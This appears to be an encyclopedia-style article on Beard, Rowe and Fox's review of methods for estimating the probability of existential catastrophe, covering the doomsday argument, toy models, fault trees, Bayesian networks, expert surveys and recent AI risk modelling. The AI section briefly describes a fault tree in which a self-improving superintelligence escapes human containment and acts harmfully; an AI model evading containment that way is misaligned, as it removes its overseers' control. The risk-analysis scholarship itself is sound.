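# Beard, Rowe and Fox's review of methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe

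## What the review covers and how it rates methods

An existential hazard is a threat that could lead to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a catastrophe that researchers commonly associate with these. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox (2020), in their *Analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, reviewed how people have estimated the probability of such threats, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. They collected published estimates, sorted the methods behind them into ten kinds and rated each kind for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy.

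Beard works at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Rowe is a philosopher, and Fox is a computer scientist. Rowe and Beard began the project without Fox and wrote a working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), with its own ratings table and an annotated list of estimates. They had presented the work in April 2018 at the Centre's two-day conference on catastrophic risk at Jesus College, Cambridge (*CCCR 2018*). The full review appeared online on 3 December 2019 and in volume 115 of the journal *Futures* in 2020. Open Book Publishers reprinted it in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

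Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that theories about the end of the world cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once". Yet anyone who must divide money and effort between, say, pandemic preparedness and asteroid detection needs some view of how likely each disaster is. So does anyone assessing a technology that can both protect and harm, where reducing one risk may raise another. Beard and colleagues argue that setting priorities requires numbers at some point, in reply to some futurists who prefer to map many possible futures without ranking them by likelihood.

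Putting numbers on these risks also has dangers, which the working paper discusses at more length. A precise figure can make people overconfident, and Rowe and Beard accept that a wrong estimate can lead to a worse decision than no estimate. They also point out that people want probabilities for different reasons. An insurer needs an accurate figure, while a government choosing between two programmes may need to know only which disaster is more likely. A group of organisations trying to act together may need only an upper bound that everyone accepts, even if that bound would be unsuitable for an insurer.

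Beard, Rowe and Fox wrote the review for what they call the Existential Risk Studies community, which consists of staff at institutes such as the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, and other scholars who deliberately direct their research at these risks. Most work alone or in small multidisciplinary groups, so the review gives weight to how hard a method is to apply.

### Two notions of probability

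On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often something has happened. Rowe and Beard's list includes an estimate by Troy Day, Jean-Baptiste André and Andrew Park, who used a record of about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years to calculate a 4% chance of a pandemic in any one year. They described this evidence as anecdotal. Another pandemic next year would raise the estimate to 11 in 251, or about 4.4%. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer if they agree on what counts as a pandemic and believe that the next year resembles the last 250. For human extinction, the same calculation gives zero, which nobody takes to be the real probability.

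On the Bayesian account, a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability assigned before considering the evidence in question, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a volcanologist gives a volcano a 10% chance of erupting this year, and then a swarm of small earthquakes begins. Such swarms precede 80% of eruptions but also occur in 20% of the years without one. The revised probability is

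(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%.

A colleague who had started at 1% would reach only about 4% on the same evidence. In most sciences this difference matters little, because further observations bring the two estimates together. Beard and colleagues note that priors matter unusually much in the study of existential risk, because evidence is sparse.

Beard, Rowe and Fox use both Bayesian and frequentist notions of probability, and they criticize the methods rather than either notion. Bayesian thinking dominates their own field, while public health researchers more often work with frequencies. Many estimates mix the two. For example, Martin Hellman, an American engineer who studied the risk of nuclear war, multiplied a historical rate of crises by the guesses of people who had lived through one.

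### What the estimates are estimates of

Beard, Rowe and Fox define risk as the probability of a threat multiplied by its expected severity, and they review only methods for estimating the probability. Probabilities alone would be enough to compare threats if they all ended in extinction, but the estimates in the collection refer to events of very different severity. Some are for extinction, some for the collapse of civilisation, and some for an event that might or might not lead to either. The estimates vary in this way because the authors defined "existential" broadly to include work from many fields.

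Ranking threats by the raw numbers in Rowe and Beard's list would be a mistake, because the choice of threshold can affect an estimate more than anything else does. The list includes a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, in which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave two figures for nuclear war within a hundred years. They put the chance of a war that could set off a chain of events ending in permanent collapse at 5%, and the chance of the permanent collapse itself, or the death of everyone, at 0.005%, a thousand times lower. The list also includes a NASA figure of 1 in 63,000 for a collision between the Earth and a particular asteroid, 2013 TV135, with an expected energy of 3,200 megatons of TNT. Such an impact would have about sixteen times the energy of the Krakatoa eruption of 1883, which would be terrible but far from enough to end humanity.

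Most of the studies also consider threats one at a time. Beard and colleagues observe that a global catastrophe usually requires an event that starts it, a breakdown of wider systems that spreads it around the world, and a failure to take adequate steps against it.

Finally, an estimate can affect the risk it measures. If people come to believe that a threat is serious, they may act to reduce it, and the original figure then looks too high. Climate researchers can deal with this by giving separate estimates for different paths of future emissions, but few other fields have anything comparable. Beard, Rowe and Fox read each estimate as a forecast for "business as usual", in which people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when someone made the estimate. They suspect that this generally overstates future danger because it leaves out new technology and better government, but they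 accept that it could also understate the danger because economic growth can make global systems more fragile.

### How the authors collected the estimates

According to the working paper's appendix, Rowe and Beard began their search with three catalogues: a list of resources on existential risk that the security expert Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. They then followed up the works these sources cited and consulted colleagues in Cambridge and elsewhere.

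This is a sensible way to find what a small field reads. But Rowe and Beard do not give the search terms, date limits or general rules for inclusion that a systematic review in medicine normally would, so a reader cannot tell what they may have missed. The 2018 list also relies heavily on Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which supplies ten of its 32 entries and the only entries under four of its 11 headings (ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences).

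The collection had roughly doubled by the time of the full review. Beard and colleagues give its size as 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard in one place and as 66 sources in another, and do not explain the difference. Both numbers exceed the number of separate publications, because a single survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is listed as five sources. About 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, rest at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

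In the notes to the review, Beard, Rowe and Fox explain a few of their exclusions. They left out a paper on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations) because its formula contained an unknown quantity that its authors had not estimated. They also left out a detailed model of nuclear war that did not produce an overall probability, and an estimate of extinction risk that its authors had meant only as an illustration.

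### The four criteria

Each criterion comes with three considerations.

Beard, Rowe and Fox rate a method's rigour by how well it uses the limited evidence available. They ask whether it can draw on a broad range of information and expertise from several perspectives, whether it has a suitable way of turning that material into a final judgement, and how easily a later user can add new information or combine several judgements made by the same method.

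To rate how well a method handles uncertainty, Beard, Rowe and Fox consider whether it lets its users quantify their confidence, whether applying it tends to ignore or compound sources of doubt, and whether it helps to identify and overcome bias. A High rating means that the method handles uncertainty well, not that its results are very uncertain.

A method's accessibility depends on how long a reasonable application takes, what expertise the person leading it needs, and any other barriers. A high rating means the method is easy to apply.

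Utility covers a method's credibility with scientists and with everyone else, its ability to supply useful quantified information, and any further insight it offers into a risk and how to manage it. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. A famous scientist's guess may impress a minister but not other scientists, and a diagram of how a nuclear alert could go wrong may be useful even if nobody trusts the probability derived from it.

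Beard, Rowe and Fox rate every method on four criteria as Very Low, Low, Medium or High, with some split ratings such as High / Medium. They describe the exercise as informal and do not treat the criteria as equally important, since the weight of each depends on why someone wants the estimate. Adding up a method's ratings to get a score would give every criterion the same weight, contrary to their approach.

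The review says little about who rated the methods. It mentions that "some evaluators" took a slightly more favourable view of one method, so more than one person gave ratings and they did not always agree. It does not name the evaluators, say how many there were or explain how they settled their differences. The 2024 reprint also has no key to the asterisks that follow some of the ratings. The discussion of individual methods suggests that they mark lower confidence. For example, Beard, Rowe and Fox are less confident in the accessibility rating for surveys of expert opinion because of disagreement about how long a "reasonable" survey takes, and that rating has an asterisk in the table. But they also express extra doubt about the rigour of structured expert elicitation, a planned procedure for drawing out and revising experts' estimates, and the table shows a split rating there with no asterisk.

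### An earlier evaluation by Tonn and Stiefel

Before this review, Tonn and Stiefel compared seven methods in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013). They argued that estimates of the risk of human extinction were high but that none came from a rigorous method suited to the task. The four established methods were asking people directly for a probability, two formal ways of combining separate pieces of evidence into a judgement, and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The three newer methods were scanning for factors that might contribute to extinction, asking people for a probability after they had thought through extinction scenarios, and having a computer work through large numbers of possible worlds.

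Their nine criteria were:

1. the effort that a method demands of the people supplying probabilities;
2. the effort needed to implement it;
3. its ability to model the extinction event itself;
4. its ability to incorporate scientific estimates of contributory events;
5. the transparency of its inputs and outputs;
6. its acceptability to academics;
7. its credibility and usefulness to policymakers;
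8. the ease of explaining it to non-experts;
9. its accuracy in other contexts.

Most of these fit into the later scheme. For instance, the first two correspond to accessibility, and the sixth, seventh and eighth to utility. The earlier list omits the handling of uncertainty, which is one of Beard, Rowe and Fox's four headings. Conversely, none of their twelve considerations directly covers whether a method has produced accurate forecasts elsewhere, although they mention track records when they discuss particular methods. This omission matters because accuracy on other questions is one of the few things about these methods that anyone can check.

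The larger difference is that Beard, Rowe and Fox set out to survey the methods behind existing estimates and judge how well people had used them, whereas they describe Tonn and Stiefel's 2013 evaluation as one made from an ideal perspective. They also included some promising methods that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods by showing all the results to a panel of experts, who would then give an overall judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox object that such a panel could obscure useful differences between methods and introduce biases of its own, and that the extra work might discourage researchers from starting. They would rather have each team choose the method that fits its purpose and resources.

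### The ratings

Beard, Rowe and Fox identify no method as best, and they rate every method Low or Very Low on at least one criterion. In the table's last column, "x-risk" means existential risk as a whole, and "none" means that they found no use of the method to quantify an existential hazard.

| Method | What it involves | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
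| Analytical approaches | Arguing from general premises, such as humanity's place in its own history, without evidence about a specific threat | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low | X-risk |
| Extrapolation and toy modelling | Turning historical frequencies or a few simple assumptions into a probability | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear, space, particle physics, asteroids |
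| Fault trees | Breaking a failure into contributing events joined by AND and OR gates | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear, AI |
| Bayesian networks | Linking variables by conditional probabilities, so that events can depend on one another | High / Medium | High | Low | Medium* | None |
| Adapting large-scale models | Reworking existing scientific models, such as climate models, to study extreme outcomes | High | High | Very Low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
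| Individual subjective opinion | Taking one person's judgement | Low / Medium | Very Low | High | Low | X-risk, climate, asteroids, nuclear |
| Aggregated opinion surveys | Taking the mean or median of many people's separate estimates | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear, x-risk |
| Weighted aggregation | Combining estimates but giving some people's more weight, for example for past accuracy | Low / Medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
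| Enhanced solicitation (structured expert elicitation) | Drawing out, discussing and revising experts' estimates by a planned procedure | High / Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear, x-risk |
| Prediction markets | Letting people trade on an outcome and reading its probability from the price | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | X-risk |

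## Estimates from arguments, historical data and models

### The doomsday argument

Some estimates of extinction risk use no evidence about any particular threat. Most of them rest on the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott, John Leslie and others developed. It treats the present as a random point in human history, or a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random draw has a 95% chance of falling outside the first 5%, so we can supposedly be 95% confident that the future is at most 19 times as long as the past. If humanity is 200,000 years old, that gives it at most 3.8 million more years. Counting people instead of years reduces the limit to about 16,000 years, assuming that about 110 billion people have lived so far and births continue at 130 million a year.

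The argument does not specify whether to count years or people, and many critics reject the idea of a random draw that includes people who do not yet exist. Published estimates vary as a result. Beard and colleagues cite Gott's estimate of a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, and Fergus Simpson's of a 20% chance that it will not survive the next century. They rate such arguments Very Low on every criterion except accessibility. The result stays the same whatever vaccines, treaties or weapons are introduced, so a government cannot use it to choose between policies.

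Beard, Rowe and Fox think the argument's only remaining use is to supply a prior, which is how Leslie used it. But the choice between years and people changed the answer above by a factor of more than 200.

One related argument connects the chance of extinction to whether we live in a computer simulation, and another connects it to whether intelligent life exists elsewhere. Neither has produced a usable number. Several publications cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate, but Pisani never published it, and Beard and colleagues report that no version is available online.

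### Historical frequencies and toy models

Counting past cases, as with the influenza pandemics, works only for events that have already happened. For anything else, researchers need a toy model.

One kind of toy model assumes that very large events lie on the same curve as smaller ones, so its estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose that 1% of outbreaks of some disease kill more than a million people. Under a power law in which outbreaks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, 0.001% of outbreaks kill more than a billion. Under an exponential curve, the share is 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000, which is effectively zero. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, while an actuarial study of influenza used an exponential curve.

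Another kind of toy model breaks an unprecedented event into a chain of more familiar ones and multiplies their probabilities. Hellman's 2008 estimate for nuclear war is an example. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the reasoning to students. To keep the work manageable he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and he split the path to such a war into four steps:

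1. Something happens that could start a crisis. Hellman found three such events in 50 years, or 6% a year: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and the American missile defence plan for Eastern Europe.
2. The event leads to a crisis. This happened in one case out of three.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. Hellman put this at 10% to 50%.
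4. The first use leads to full-scale war. He again used 10% to 50%.

The product is

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005,

or 0.02% to 0.5% a year. If the risk stays constant, that comes to between 2% and 39% over a century.

The first two steps together amount to one crisis in 50 years. Hellman multiplies three potential triggers in 50 years by one crisis in three triggers, so the number of triggers cancels out, and he would have got the same 2% a year if he had found six or ten. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of something that has happened once in 50 years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year, but Hellman allows only that 1% or 4% would also be defensible.

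The third step is a judgement about what might have happened in 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave too little thought to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. The argument is reasonable, but using Bundy's 1% would have lowered the bottom of the final range tenfold. Beard and colleagues criticise Hellman for openly choosing his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

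The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, as Hellman accepts. In a later chapter, Hellman suggests that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. If so, the danger in that month was more than 79 times the monthly average, and a long-run average is a poor guide to the risk in a particular year.

The widest disagreement in the review concerns laboratory research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who favoured a moratorium on the work, and Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did it, separately estimated the chance that it would cause a pandemic. They used the same toy model, which multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected in the laboratory by the chance that the infection escapes control. According to Beard and colleagues, their results differ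 by a factor of more than ten million.

A disagreement that large does not require an absurd difference on any one input. If two people differ by a factor of about 3,200 on each of two probabilities, their products can differ by a factor of about ten million. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of past laboratory infections, but Fouchier objected that anyone using such records must account for rising safety standards. The estimate depends almost entirely on how far the record of other laboratories applies to this one, and the model does not help to decide that.

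Even estimates for natural hazards, which have a much longer record, can be disputed. Robert Decker's estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is popular with existential risk researchers, but volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Jeffrey Love compared two estimates for extreme solar storms and concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

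### Near misses and missing disasters

Counting only the disasters that happened wastes the information in near misses. Beard and colleagues illustrate this with asteroids of a size that hits the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would have a 67% chance of containing no impacts, in which case a simple count would give a rate of zero. But a circle with ten times the Earth's radius has a hundred times its area, so if we ignore gravity, about 40 such asteroids should pass through that circle in a century. Dividing a count of 40 by a hundred gives 0.4 impacts a century, which matches the true rate of 0.004 a year.

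Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, recommends this kind of "counterfactual analysis" for shipping, aviation and terrorism too. It works well for asteroids because geometry fixes the ratio of near misses to hits. Nobody knows the ratio for nuclear crises, and Hellman's third step is a guess at it.

A different problem arises with disasters that would have left nobody to record them. Suppose that some event had a 50% chance of happening in the past, and that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Among all the possible histories that contain survivors, the event happened in only

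(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

The survivors would therefore tend to think the event much rarer than it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this gap in the record the anthropic shadow. The gap is larger for deadlier events, and for an event that nobody could survive, the record is empty whatever the true probability. Max Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the effect when they estimated the risk from particle physics experiments, but most estimates from historical data don't account for it.

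Beard and colleagues rate extrapolation and toy models Low on every criterion except accessibility. They add that the method looks most useful to people who trust the historical record too much. The rating seems fair for nuclear war and laboratory accidents, but harsher for asteroids, where the counts are good and the physics is well understood.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers developed fault trees to work out how a complicated system might fail. The analyst writes the failure at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate means any one of them is enough. If two independent events have probabilities p and q, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small.

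Trouble starts when the events are not independent. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. An AND gate gives a 1% chance that both fail. But suppose that a power cut, which happens 5% of the time, disables both. To keep each safeguard's total failure rate at 10%, each must fail about 5.3% of the time when the power is on. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 5.3%,

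more than five times the first answer. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. The chance that all three fail is still about 5%, while a tree that treats them as independent gives 0.1%.

A fault tree can include the power cut as a separate event, but this becomes awkward when there are many shared causes. A Bayesian network handles them more naturally. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of the variables that directly influence it, and Bayes' rule is used to update probabilities throughout the network when new evidence arrives. In the example, someone who sees one safeguard fail should raise the probability that the other has failed from 10% to 53%. This makes it easier to learn from near misses. The drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows.

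This is why Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks well above fault trees for handling uncertainty but below them for accessibility. They are less sure how useful either method is, because a wrong diagram can give decision-makers false confidence.

The best worked example is the fault tree in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), which covers a war that begins when American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. In the tree, such a war usually requires a serious false alarm, its promotion to a warning that reaches the leaders, and a decision to launch. The false alarm can come from ordinary faults or from a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles enemy missiles. During a crisis, even a minor alarm may be enough if operators cannot explain it in time.

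For the rate of alarms, they used American records from 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year. They took the chance of a crisis partly from Hellman. They then gave each uncertain input a range, drew values from the ranges at random and repeated the calculation 10,000 times, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation. The result in the June 2013 preprint is a 90% interval of 0.02% to 7% a year, with a median of 0.9%. If leaders would never launch in calm periods, the interval is 0.001% to 5%. (Rowe and Beard give a single range of 0.001% to 7%, which runs from the bottom of the second interval to the top of the first.)

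The model's treatment of false alarms probably pushes these figures up. No false alarm has ever led to a launch, so Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the chance of one doing so without any examples. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the alarms that had ended harmlessly. After ten harmless alarms, this method still gives an average chance of 1 in 12 that the next one leads to a launch. They point out that halving the number of false alarms in the model does not halve the risk, because it also leaves less evidence that alarms are harmless. However, they think the total may be too low because the tree omits many routes to war.

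They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. The comparisons between policies are probably the most useful part. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the model's median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both forces at lowered alert half the time would reduce it only to 0.5%.

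### Adapting large scientific models

Some researchers adapt existing models of the climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits to study catastrophes. For instance, Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan used climate models to estimate the probability of catastrophic warming, and the risk modelling company AIR Worldwide simulated a modern recurrence of the 1918 influenza. Beard, Rowe and Fox rate this approach highly on everything except accessibility, because only people who know a model well can alter it without breaking it.

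Those high ratings apply to work done well. Most large models are built to describe likely outcomes, and catastrophes appear in them only as outliers. When a few runs of a climate model show extreme warming, researchers disagree about whether they indicate a real risk or a failure of the model. Checking the model against the past century does not settle this, because it tests the model over a little more than one degree of warming and reveals much less about how it behaves at six. Asteroid models are easier to trust at the extremes because the same laws of motion govern large and small objects.

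Beard and colleagues are wary of reading the chance of disaster directly from a model's stated margin of error, and of "correcting" a model's output because the modeller supposedly got one parameter wrong. Both shortcuts rely on the original model's reputation to support a new estimate, without the work that earned that reputation.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All these methods produce a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

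P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A scientific report supplies only the first term on the right, P(X | A). Suppose that estimate is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

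A one in a thousand chance that an argument is seriously flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing the underlying theory, the model and the calculations separately, since any of them can be wrong. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

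The correction makes a large difference only when the calculated probability is tiny. It could easily be much larger than an estimate of one in a billion, but it would barely change an estimate of 10%. For most estimates, an unknown flaw might just as well make the true risk lower as higher. But the true risk can't be much lower than an estimate of one in a billion, because that estimate is already close to zero.

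In the laboratory dispute, for example, someone who was 99% sure of Fouchier's estimate and gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's a 1% chance of being right should still adopt a figure about 100,000 times higher than Fouchier's.

### Models of AI risk

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Beard and colleagues cite a fault tree by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who also co-wrote the nuclear study. It follows one route to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Broadly, a catastrophe requires that such an AI comes into existence, that people fail to contain it and that it then acts harmfully. Barrett and Baum later used the tree with Roman Yampolskiy to locate disagreements between experts. The tree shows where a precaution might prevent a catastrophe, but the probabilities still have to come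 from opinion.

Recent modellers have mostly turned to nearer and more measurable harms. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues set out a method developed at the organisation SaferAI. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

They first choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Then they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. In an invented example, 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises these inputs moderately, to 120 groups, three attempts, an 8% success rate and $1.2 million per success, the total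 more than triples to about $35 million.

The authors estimate the figures without AI from historical data and case studies. They estimate what AI adds with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and to estimate each input on that assumption. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test scores to risk. The experts follow a modified Delphi procedure, and the authors also try language models as substitute experts. Finally, they fit probability distributions to the answers and run them through a Bayesian network that contains small fault trees.

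As a check, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person. It shows that the process can catch numbers an expert finds implausible, but the remaining numbers could still be wrong.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge their simplifications. They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Their estimates also describe uncertainty about average outcomes, so they probably understate the total risk where a few enormous losses account for much of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend separately modelling these extreme losses, which are the main concern for anyone interested in existential risk.

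Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors, including Murray, build AI risk models themselves. They find no agreement on which method, such as fault trees or Bayesian networks, suits a given AI risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Modelling these connections is laborious because even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

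A set of scenarios always leaves some out, so many current estimates may be lower bounds, which makes them poor evidence that a system is safe. Most models also treat attack and defence as fixed, although real attackers and defenders adapt. Benchmarks measure performance under controlled conditions, and experts have to guess how it carries over to real use. Using language models as the experts is also a concern because the systems under assessment would be helping to assess themselves.

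The hardest problem is validation. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against the event itself, as insurers check flood models against floods, and the model's purpose is to help avoid that event. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its predictions with the results of trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. A government can still use the results if the models disagree about the size of a risk but agree on which precaution reduces it most.

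The work on AI does not yet justify changing the "none" that Beard, Rowe and Fox entered for Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues measure annual economic damage, and although they believe their method could extend to biological weapons and loss of control over AI, they have not tested it there in depth. Some of the researchers behind the workshop paper have proposed a second Bayesian network, for judging when an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that calls for government action, but it too concerns cyberattacks. Researchers have shown that Bayesian networks are practical for some AI risks, but they did so partly by leaving out many of the dependencies behind the method's High rating for uncertainty.

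## Estimates from expert judgement, surveys and markets

About 45% of the sources that Beard and colleagues collected rely at least partly on opinion, including all of those on artificial intelligence. The quality of opinion-based estimates depends on whom researchers ask, how they ask and what they do with the answers.

### One person's judgement

In a 2003 book meant as a warning, the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation will survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Beard and colleagues class this figure among opinions offered without clear reasoning. It is about the survival of civilisation, so it is not a direct estimate of the chance of extinction.

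The economist Nicholas Stern put the chance of extinction by the end of the century at 10%. He needed the figure to set a discount rate in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury, where he had to weigh present costs against distant benefits. One reason to give distant benefits less weight is that nobody may be alive to enjoy them. A 10% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.1% a year, so a benefit a hundred years away counts for about 90% of the same benefit today. Most of Stern's readers wanted a steeper discount, and Rowe and Beard report that he chose the highest rate he thought justifiable. The figure has since become one of the most widely cited estimates of extinction risk. Rowe and Beard also think that Rees's statements influenced Stern, in which case the two estimates give each other little support.

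Other authors show more of their reasoning. John Halstead put the probability of catastrophic warming at about 3.5% by estimating how likely various concentrations of greenhouse gases are, and how likely each is to warm the planet by more than 10 degrees. Readers can therefore see that the figure depends on the 10-degree threshold, and can dispute that choice.

Tonn and Stiefel described several even more explicit methods. An assessor can divide the risk into threats that do not overlap and estimate each one, or imagine many extinction scenarios and judge what share of all possible futures they represent. In evidential reasoning, the assessor weighs one piece of evidence at a time and leaves some probability uncommitted. In an example from Beard and colleagues, humanity's adaptability might support survival for the next 1,000 years with a weight of 30% and extinction with 10%, leaving 60%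 undecided. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such weights across pieces of evidence, multiplies them, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. If a second piece of evidence supports survival with 10% and extinction with 20%, the combined weights are 32% for survival, 23% for extinction and 45% undecided. Someone who disagrees about one piece of evidence can change its weights and recalculate.

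Beard and colleagues found no good use of these methods in the field, although the methods require little more than writing down one's assumptions. They also report that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, yet few people who publish estimates mention having had any. This may be partly because audiences often accept a figure from one well-known person more readily than one from a group.

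### Averaging many opinions

When people err in different directions, combining their judgements cancels much of the error. The Marquis de Condorcet worked this out for yes-or-no questions in 1785. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because they have all learned the same mistaken theory, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it even less likely to be right. Independence is also hard to achieve in a small field whose members read the same books and attend the same conferences.

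In an influential survey in July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford for their best guesses of the chance of human extinction before 2100. The median estimates were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 2% from an engineered pandemic, 1% from nuclear war and 0.05% from a natural pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

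Later authors took the figures more seriously. According to Rowe and Beard, the survey is the only source for Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates of unknown risks, and one of several for their estimates of risks from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the pandemic figures as one of three approaches to biological risk. The 2% for engineered pandemics is about 0.02% a year when spread evenly over the years to 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations for laboratory research, terrorism and biological warfare add up to at most 0.0003% a year, roughly 80 times less. This gap is a reason to be cautious about using either number alone.

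Vincent Müller and Bostrom conducted a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They approached 550 people, mostly through AI conferences and a Greek AI association, and 170 replied. The respondents had to assume that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. They gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", a mean probability of 18%. Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The 352 respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

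These two results may be closer than they look, because a few high answers can raise a mean well above the median. If 80 out of 100 people say 1% and the other 20 say 86%, the mean is 18% and the median is 1%.

Both surveys also asked what would happen if such machines existed. To get an overall risk, it is tempting to multiply the group's answer by its median estimate of the chance that someone builds them. Beard and colleagues warn that this can go wrong, as three invented experts show:

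| Expert | Chance that superintelligence arrives | Chance that it then causes extinction | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

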